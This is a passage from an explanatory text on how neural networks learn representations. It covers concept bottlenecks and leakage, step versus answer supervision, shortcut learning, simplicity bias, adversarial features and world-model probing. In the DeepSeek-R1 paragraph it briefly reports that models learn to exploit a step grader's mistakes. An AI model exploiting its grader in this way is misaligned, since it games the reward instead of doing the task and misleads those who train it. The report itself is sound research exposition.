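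In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background did not reliably predict it.

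### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can set the bone-spur unit to "absent" and rerun the head. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were replaced, because its head had learned from true labels. The simulation assumes that the person correcting the network makes no mistakes.

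Replacing the concepts with their true values can also increase the error, as it did slightly when the researchers lowered λ to 0.01 on the x-rays. The head had learned to use the encoder's outputs, which no longer matched the concepts well.

### Leakage

A unit trained to carry one concept can also carry other information that helps the final prediction, which researchers call leakage. It is possible because a concept is usually a yes-or-no matter, while the unit's activity can take any value in between. Activities of 0.8 and 0.9 both count as "present", but the head can treat them differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

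I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the final target, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the graded activities, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. Leakage is therefore the extra knowledge of y that one gains from the activities after learning the concepts themselves.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept and repeated this for each of the ten. For comparison, they gave a head the true value of the same concept. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts, while the jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so the unit in those networks must have carried information beyond its concept. Networks trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to the comparison, so the researchers attributed the extra information to joint training.

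Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks too. They trained an encoder to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so every concept target was 0. A head then learned to predict from the encoder's two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although guessing from the concepts themselves would give only 50%. An output of 0.004 fits the target about as well as 0.001, but the difference still reflects how much an image resembles a 4. The "is 4" outputs correlated strongly with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

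Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them hold, but they gave the network labels for only two of the concepts. A predictor given the true values of those two ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained network reached 99.9%, so its two concept units must also have carried information about the third concept. Adding a third unit with no assigned concept did not reliably confine the missing concept to that unit. In a separate experiment, removing the correlations between units did not stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

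### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes networks with independently learned, rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding also removes the accuracy that came from leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident in rounding because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units can capture a lot about the images.

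Limiting a network to named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes bird classifiers trained with only 22 named concepts. A network limited to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional hidden units without concept targets identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate network must get the missing information elsewhere, and that this is harmless if corrections still work.

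To make these corrections work, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second loss on the final prediction, computed after replacing all the concept activities with their true values. With this loss, correcting concepts improved the 522-unit network's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the network restricted to concepts, compared with 2.0 without the second loss.

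People will rarely correct every concept, however, and correcting only some can make the final output less accurate. Suppose the head adds two units with true values 1 and 0, and the encoder outputs 0.7 and 0.3. The errors cancel, so the final output is 1, which is correct. Correcting only the first unit raises the output to 1.3, and correcting the second as well brings it back to 1.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, looked for this effect in bird classifiers with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. The researchers then penalized every increase in loss from correcting one more concept, which reduced the proportion to 51.4%,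 while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the harm was slight even without the penalty, as the largest rise in loss averaged 0.0054. But correcting one mistake is still not guaranteed to improve the prediction.

Other remedies reduce the leakage itself. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises surplus information in the concept units and reports that accuracy rises with every group of concepts corrected. But a model can also score low on leakage because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one that predicts the label from the image instead.

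### Supervising steps or only the answer

Many problems have a series of intermediate results, like the steps of a worked solution in mathematics. People can label these steps or only the final answer.

The early comparisons for language models concerned written steps, which are outputs rather than hidden activities. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on full worked solutions to school math problems and rewarded another only for correct final answers. The models gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

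In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 judgements of individual solution steps and used them to train a model to grade solutions. When the model chose among up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 harder problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers. The two graders had different training data, but labelling the steps also worked better in a smaller, controlled comparison.

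Answer-only training later worked better than these results suggested. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and output format, without grading its reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The team had tried grading individual reasoning steps but stopped, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

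### Exact targets for a hidden state

Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, supervised a transformer's hidden activities on tasks where a simulator can compute the correct state after every step. In one task, a program folds a sheet of paper several times and punches holes through it, and the network has to list the cells that end up with holes. In the other, a program shifts the rows and columns of a grid. Small additional heads used the hidden activities to predict the exact state after each operation, such as how many layers of paper lay at each place. The heads' errors passed back into the network along with the ordinary next-word error. The network did not have to compute its answer from the predicted state, as it would in a concept bottleneck.

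Training used programs of one to four operations, and the test used five to eight. Gokul and Meher also varied how the network encodes each word's position. Absolute encoding gives every position its own code, while rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between words. The table shows the percentage of answers with every cell correct, averaged over three seeds.

| Position encoding | State targets | Paper folding | Grid shifting |
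|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Rotary | No | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7 | 59.8 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 66.7% to state supervision, but rotary encoding alone accounts for nearly all of it. Training with random or scrambled state targets also did badly, but all of those runs used absolute encoding. Even correct targets barely helped with that encoding, so the runs cannot show that the targets had to be correct.

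The evidence of a benefit is better in the largest network, which has 26 million weights. State targets raised its accuracy on folding from 54.6% to 62.8%, and all five seeds improved, though networks of two smaller sizes gained almost nothing. Networks that had learned one task with state targets also adapted better to the other task, by 8.5 points in one direction and 3.5 in the reverse. The number of supervised steps hardly mattered in a single-seed run, where accuracy on unfamiliar programs was 9.9% with targets for every step, 10.1% with a target for one step per program, and 9.5% with none.

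Before training, Gokul and Meher registered a prediction that state targets would compress the part of the representation that tracks the program into fewer dimensions. Their data refuted it. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the last layer rose from 19 to 26, and only one of their measures of dimension fell. Removing the eight directions in which a probe had found the state did not change accuracy, whereas removing the eight directions of greatest variation changed it by 15 points.

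They keep the weaker claim that the supervised network's hidden state moves in smaller and more regular steps as the program proceeds. The average step was 0.44 in their units, compared with 1.18 without supervision or rotary encoding. But regular movement is evidently not enough for generalisation, because the supervised network with absolute encoding had an average step of 0.45 and solved only 2.6% of the longer folding programs.

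### What a name leaves to training

Assigning a named variable to a unit or read-out gives it a target on every labelled example, but the network receives only the target values, not the variable's name. In the teacher's box, the round objects are also the red ones, so units trained on "round" and "red" would have identical targets, and the unit she calls "round" could respond to colour.

The bird data have a similar weakness, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. Anything that identifies the species therefore predicts the label for its wings. Margeloiu and colleagues estimated which pixels affected each concept unit and found that the "wing pattern" unit depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They caution that their methods for estimating this may not suit these networks.

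A unit's target does not determine how the head uses the unit, either. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, 22 hidden units had no concept targets at all. During training, the procedure sometimes overwrote them with the true values of 22 concepts and trained the network on the error in the resulting prediction. The head learned to use these values, so correcting them improved the network's predictions. The units' own activities also came to match the concepts fairly well, and were higher for a case with the concept than for one without it about 81% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation is that once the head uses a particular unit for a concept, the encoder can reduce the final error most simply by supplying the concept there.

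## Which regularities a network picks up when several fit

The teacher's confusion of "round" with "red" can arise in any network trained on known outcomes. An error signal depends only on whether a change in a unit's activity would bring the outputs closer to the targets. A property of the input can reduce the error because it causes the outcome, defines the class, or happened to accompany the class in the training examples, and backpropagation does not distinguish these cases.

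Animals can also learn a different cue from the one their trainers intend. In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof, but people later discovered that he was responding to his trainer's unconscious signals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of the same underlying problem, which they called shortcut learning. For example, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network does well on most photographs but may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

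The idea is still widely used, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes that a feature is spurious if, during training but not in later use, it adds information about the target beyond what the intended feature provides. This definition covers a hospital's ink marks, which gave the skin-cancer classifier information that the spot itself might not. It leaves out the teacher's box, where a network can learn "red" even though shape already determines every target and colour adds nothing. The broader definition used here, a regularity that predicts the training targets but fails where the intended one holds, covers both cases.

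### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature to test whether a network uses whichever regularity is most reliable. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels, measured in the paper's two-class data as the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

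Researchers generated each example from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it between 50% and 90% of the time. A fixed random embedding spread the two numbers over a 100-component input. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution by a constant. After training, they measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. This difference, called the shortcut bias, can range from −1 to 1.

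When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too heavily on the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred this shortcut even when it was less reliable than the other feature, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones on the same data, and networks with a nonlinearity were more biased than those without one.

The small bias of linear networks is consistent with the earlier example, in which a single output unit relied more on colour once a sensor reported red as 2 instead of 1. Shape and colour always agreed in that example, so many settings of the weights had zero loss, and the scale of the inputs determined which one training reached. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is sometimes wrong, so the loss has one best linear solution. Rescaling an input changes its weight in that solution but not the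 predictions.

For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for which feature has more influence. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class average from zero, which grows with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04. Taken at face value, the condition means that amplifying the less reliable feature by a factor of 1.24 is enough to make it more influential than the other. The derivation uses an approximate kernel and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. It gives the direction of the preference but not its size, because the two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives.

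The same preference appeared with images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours depended on the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to predict the label. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more. With an availability ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may be one reason classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

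On images from the Waterbirds dataset, ResNet-18 also relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the birds, cutting out patches of background, or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

Availability is harder to define outside such experiments. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival measures of how simple a feature is for a network, including how well a linear probe can decode it before training, how slowly it varies with the input, how few input directions it depends on, and how short its description is. Measuring availability from the course of training is also difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label, and a measure that partly reflects predictivity cannot serve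 as a separate explanation. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the amplification before training.

### How an easy feature starves the others

When two features predict the same target, a network may ignore one because it learns both from the same error. Whichever feature reduces that error first leaves less of it to drive learning of the other. Learning order does not by itself explain this, because in the linear theory of learning order, a network learns weaker modes later but still learns them.

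Suppose a logistic output unit gives the probability p of the correct class, whose target is 1. With cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the unit's total input is

output error signal = p − target

At the start, the network gives the correct outcome a probability p of 0.5, and the error signal is −0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99, the error signal is −0.01. Backpropagation multiplies the corrections to all earlier weights by the error signal, so if nothing else has changed, the push towards any other feature is one fiftieth of what it was.

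A unit with two inputs shows the cumulative effect. Both inputs always have the sign of the correct class, but the easy one has size 3 and the hard one size 1. The unit has no bias, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes the easy input's weight three times as much as the hard one's. To give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the weighted sum of the inputs must reach a size of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The easy input contributes 4.14 of this and the hard one 0.46. Without the easy input, the hard one would have had to contribute all 4.6. If the two inputs disagree after the unit reaches 0.99, it gives a probability of 0.975 to the class that the easy one indicates. More training barely helps, because doubling the hard input's contribution to 0.92 takes about 95 times as long as the training needed to reach 0.99.

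*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength. They proved that in a lazily trained network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof applies to two-class problems with weight decay and a small amount of coupling.

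They also trained a network with 500 hidden ReLUs to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the groups until a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring the curve back, but replacing the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs did. In their equations, this change removes the coupling between the features. It also stops p from getting so close to 1 that the error disappears.

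Exceptions to the easy feature limit starvation. Suppose the easy feature indicates the right class in 95 of 100 examples and the hard one in all of them. A network that uses only the easy feature has the lowest loss when it gives the indicated class a probability of 0.95. The error is then 0.05 in size on 95 examples and 0.95 on the other five. Both groups push the hard feature's weight in the same direction, with a total of 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.5, compared with 50 at the start. For other shares the same calculation gives:

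| Examples in which the easy feature is right | Push left for the hard feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | approaches 0% |

If the easy feature fails on even one example in a hundred, the error on those exceptions still pushes the network to some extent towards learning the hard feature. But a large network can also remove that error by memorising the exceptions, as the experiments with partly random labels showed, and then it need not learn the hard feature.

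### How extreme the preference is

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely exclusively on a simple feature, a much stronger effect than excess reliance. They built data sets in which a simple feature and one or more complex features all predicted the label. One data set paired handwritten digits, the simple feature, with CIFAR-10 photographs, the complex one. After training, they randomised the simple feature in the test examples and left the complex features intact. On their artificial data, the performance of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks fell to chance. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference. Four standard image networks showed the same bias on the digits and photographs, and the result also held with other optimisers, weight decay and dropout.

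Many architectures shared the preference, which is evidence that it does not come from a flaw in one design. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks.

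On more natural images, however, networks also use features other than the simplest one. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, reliance on the background rose gradually as the background became more predictive. The ordinary Waterbirds networks described earlier had a worst-group accuracy of 59%, whereas a network that used only the background would have scored close to zero on birds in the wrong surroundings. The background in Waterbirds does not always match the bird, and those networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably made features of birds more available to them. As of 2026, simplicity bias is a well-supported tendency whose strength depends on the data and the starting weights. Its extreme form occurs mainly in tasks where a much simpler feature always predicts the correct answer.

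### Predictive features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed this weakness to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that small alterations can reverse. Unlike backgrounds and textures, which people can see, these patterns mean nothing to people.

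The researchers tested the explanation by altering and relabelling images. For instance, they took a picture of a dog, chose another class, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog to any person. They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary images with their ordinary labels.

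In the first version of the data, the new labels were random, so a picture's non-robust features predicted its label but its visible content did not. In the second, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat. The visible content then predicted the labels too, but in a way that would give wrong answers on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts that networks could learn the non-robust features even from this second version and generalise to the original data. These features must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the classes there.

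Using non-robust features is not a mistake under the loss, because the labels do not distinguish patterns that people would accept as evidence from patterns they cannot see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial images do not use these features but exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. Predictive features that people cannot interpret exist whether or not that argument is right.

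### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's more general law.

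Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in unseen orbits. They then fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small data sets, whose targets were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave different outputs for states in which these quantities were nearly the same, though a network that relied on the quantities should treat such states alike. They also often gave similar outputs for very different states.

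In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A planet's own mass affects this force but hardly affects its orbit, so for the force magnitudes they included two labelled points from every test orbit, which left only the distance from the sun to account for. They then used a formula-searching program to summarise the network's predictions on five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities. Because a formula fitted to inaccurate predictions is likely to look strange anyway, the five formulas are better evidence that the network had no usable force law than that it followed five different ones.

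The result held when the researchers simplified the task to two bodies of similar mass. In a small additional test, they gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten known force values per solar system and asked them to fill in others. These models also mostly did poorly, though the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks had originally been trained to predict legal moves, and distinguishing between boards that allow the same next moves does little to lower the loss on that task. The original training still helped with other questions about the board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn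 to say which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

Two later papers attribute the orbit result to the experiment's set-up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the problem was how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. In the trained network, a linear probe could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without accurate positions, the network could not have computed distances, let alone forces.

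Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to keep long predictions stable. They varied how many earlier positions the network could use and probed for two sets of quantities. The table shows approximately how much of the variation in these quantities a linear probe recovered.

| Earlier positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
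|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

Basic mechanics explains the upper row. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The orbits and the loss function were the same in both cases, but the longer history gave more accurate predictions, so in that sense the ellipse was the better solution. One limitation is that every orbit in this data had a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position and was easier to compute than in the original study. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test whether the network used the force.

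In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning test can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment and left the trained network unchanged, a linear probe's readings followed Newton's inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05, because the network had come to rely on constants such as mass and had discarded changing quantities such as speed and distance.

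This warning about the method is fair, but a correlation of 0.90 does not establish that the network worked with forces. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe could also recover about 90% of the variation in the force from networks that encoded ellipses. And if training a network on a related task immediately erases its knowledge of a law, that knowledge helps little with the task. The three studies disagree about what the original network encoded, but none gives a reason to think that predicting positions accurately was enough to make it apply Newton's law elsewhere.

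### When the intended regularity wins

The preference for simple, available features is also part of the reason networks work at all, because it makes them less likely to memorise their training examples. Researchers often compare this preference to Occam's razor. Pezeshki and colleagues note that if the strongest feature in training is also the strongest in later use, starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only fit accidents of the training set. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the preference can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. A network may perform worse on one group of examples because another is simpler for it to learn, even when the data contain both in equal numbers. The preference's value therefore depends on whether the simple regularity holds for every kind of input the network will receive.

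Varied data can make the intended regularity the easiest one to learn by including exceptions to the simpler one. Suppose a network classifies birds, and the background matches the right class in 95% of images. A network that ignores the bird has to memorize the remaining images one by one, and their number grows with the data set. A feature of the bird covers them all at once. But variation helps only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million different solar systems, and an ellipse describes the orbits in all of them. Training on another ten million would not have pushed the network toward learning forces. Shortening the history did, because it made the ellipse hard to extract.

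Varied tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose several tasks share a hidden layer. Each task has its own shortcut, and one harder feature helps with all of them. In the linear theory of learning order, a feature that contributes equally to k targets is √k times as strong as it would be with one target. If each shortcut is three times as strong as the shared feature would be with one task, the shared feature becomes stronger than the shortcuts once it helps with more than nine tasks. The family-tree network is a small example, since generation and branch of the family each helped to answer many questions. It is reasonable to expect the same in large networks, but this has not been established.

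A network is most likely to learn a shortcut, then, when a highly available feature predicts the right answer on nearly every training example and the intended feature adds little or nothing. The teacher's box is such a case. Once she knows that colour is the problem, she can fix it by varying the colours or removing them. With the features that Ilyas and colleagues described, she could look at every picture in the training set and still not know what to vary or remove.

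## What a representation shows about what the network uses

The teacher might also want to know whether a network she has already trained relies on colour. A probe could show that colour is present in the hidden layer, but not that the network uses it. The probe also wouldn't show the feature's strength, which is how much of the hidden activity varies with colour.

A hidden layer with two units can illustrate the difference between whether a feature is present, how strongly it is represented and how much the output depends on it. Let shape be 1 for round objects and −1 for others, let colour be 1 for red objects and −1 for others, and let all four combinations be equally common. The first unit's activity is 3 × colour, and the second's is shape. Their variances are 9 and 1, so colour accounts for 90% of the variation in the layer and shape for 10%. A probe can read both features perfectly.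 But if the head's weights on the two units are 0 and 1, the output depends only on shape, the weaker feature. If the weights are 1/3 and 1, both features affect the output equally, because the larger weight on shape makes up for its smaller activity.

A network can also use a feature that its hidden layer encodes only in a form that a simple probe cannot read. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation uses each intermediate result, but nobody can read that result without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many purposes, and the researchers suggest that similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler codes.

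### An easy feature and a hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) compared how strongly a network represents two features that it uses in the same way. Each input was a list of 32 binary numbers, and the network had a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was the parity of four others, meaning whether an odd number of them were on. It is hard because knowing three of the four inputs gives no evidence about the answer. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and a four-layer network learned to compute both perfectly on held-out examples.

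The researchers measured strength by predicting the hidden activities from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does:

R² = 1 − (average of |h(x) − ĥ(x)|²) / (average of |h(x)|²)

h(x) is the list of hidden activities for an input x, after subtracting each unit's average, and ĥ(x) is a linear regression's prediction of h(x) from the feature's value alone. In the two-unit example, R² is 90% for colour and 10% for shape. In the last hidden layer of the trained network, R² was over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

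The network still used both features. To show this, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the network's typical activities with and without a feature, then changed its activities by adding or subtracting multiples of that difference. Doing this for the easy feature could reverse the easy answer on every test example without affecting the hard answer. The same method worked for the hard feature with smaller changes.

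Researchers often simplify a representation by keeping only its top principal components, the directions in which activities vary most. In this layer, keeping only the top two or three would miss half of what the network computes. With two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than chance with fewer than four.

A linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, so the feature was present before training. During training it kept getting stronger long after the network had mastered the easy task, and it grew most while the network was improving at the hard one.

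### Where the difference in strength comes from

One explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to end up stronger. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap between the two features narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other explanation is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, it can compute exclusive-or as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods need different intermediate features, and a regression on the final answer may explain none of their activity. Suppose a hidden unit counts how many of the four parity inputs are on, which is a natural first step. Over the 16 possible patterns, its average activity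 is 2 whether the parity is even or odd. The regression on parity therefore explains 0% of the unit's variation, although the unit helps to compute parity.

To include such activity, the researchers gave the regression a separate indicator for each of the 16 patterns, so it could capture any function of the four inputs. This change alone left a large gap. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. However, the wider measure counts everything in the layer that depends on those four inputs, so the result does not show that parity itself is a strong feature.

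Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activities by a distance d and is present in a fraction p of examples, it adds d²p(1 − p) to the variance, which is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one. In transformers, features that the network had to report earlier in its output also tended to explain more variance.

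Networks do not always represent easy features more strongly than hard ones. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour when trained on images of single objects, although they learned colour first. The simple networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly by the end of training when they were trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. These tasks were all small and artificial, but the researchers cite compatible results from networks trained on ImageNet.

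How strongly a network represents a feature still affects what classifiers trained on that representation learn to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, which was represented more strongly.

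### A shortcut in the head, the intended feature in the encoder

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed a bird on its matching background. The networks' worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 94%, close to the 95.5% of networks trained on grey backgrounds. The networks could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds outweighed that information in their predictions.

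Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to correct the weighting without changing the encoder. They replaced the head of an ordinarily trained network with one trained on a small data set in which every combination of class and shortcut was equally common. The table shows the results on four tasks, with averages weighted by how common each group was in training.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
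|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Group of people mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average fell because the shortcut helps on the common combinations. The new heads matched or came close to the best existing methods, most of which retrain the whole network.

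All of these networks started from weights trained on much larger collections of images or text, so they may have had some of the intended features from the beginning. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always predicted the class, the networks got every test image wrong in at least one of the groups where the two halves disagreed. Yet a new head on the same encoder was highly accurate for two of the three kinds of harder picture. The third kind, photographs of cars and trucks, differed most in difficulty from the digits. With these photographs, the encoder did not learn the harder feature well enough when the digit was always right, but it did when the digit was right in only 99% of training examples. This fits the account of gradient starvation, in which even a few exceptions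 leave some error from which the network can learn the harder feature.

The experiments do not show that the encoder always contains what is needed. An ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images with conflicting cues by shape instead of texture. Training a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the resulting classifier "remains susceptible to spurious correlations". Collecting the balanced data also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

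### Whether different networks converge

The targets do not specify what the hidden layer should represent, but this would matter little if separately trained networks all ended with the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks' representations are converging. They propose that, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The theorem that networks with the same output probabilities have representations that agree up to a linear map does not cover this claim, because vision and language models have different outputs.

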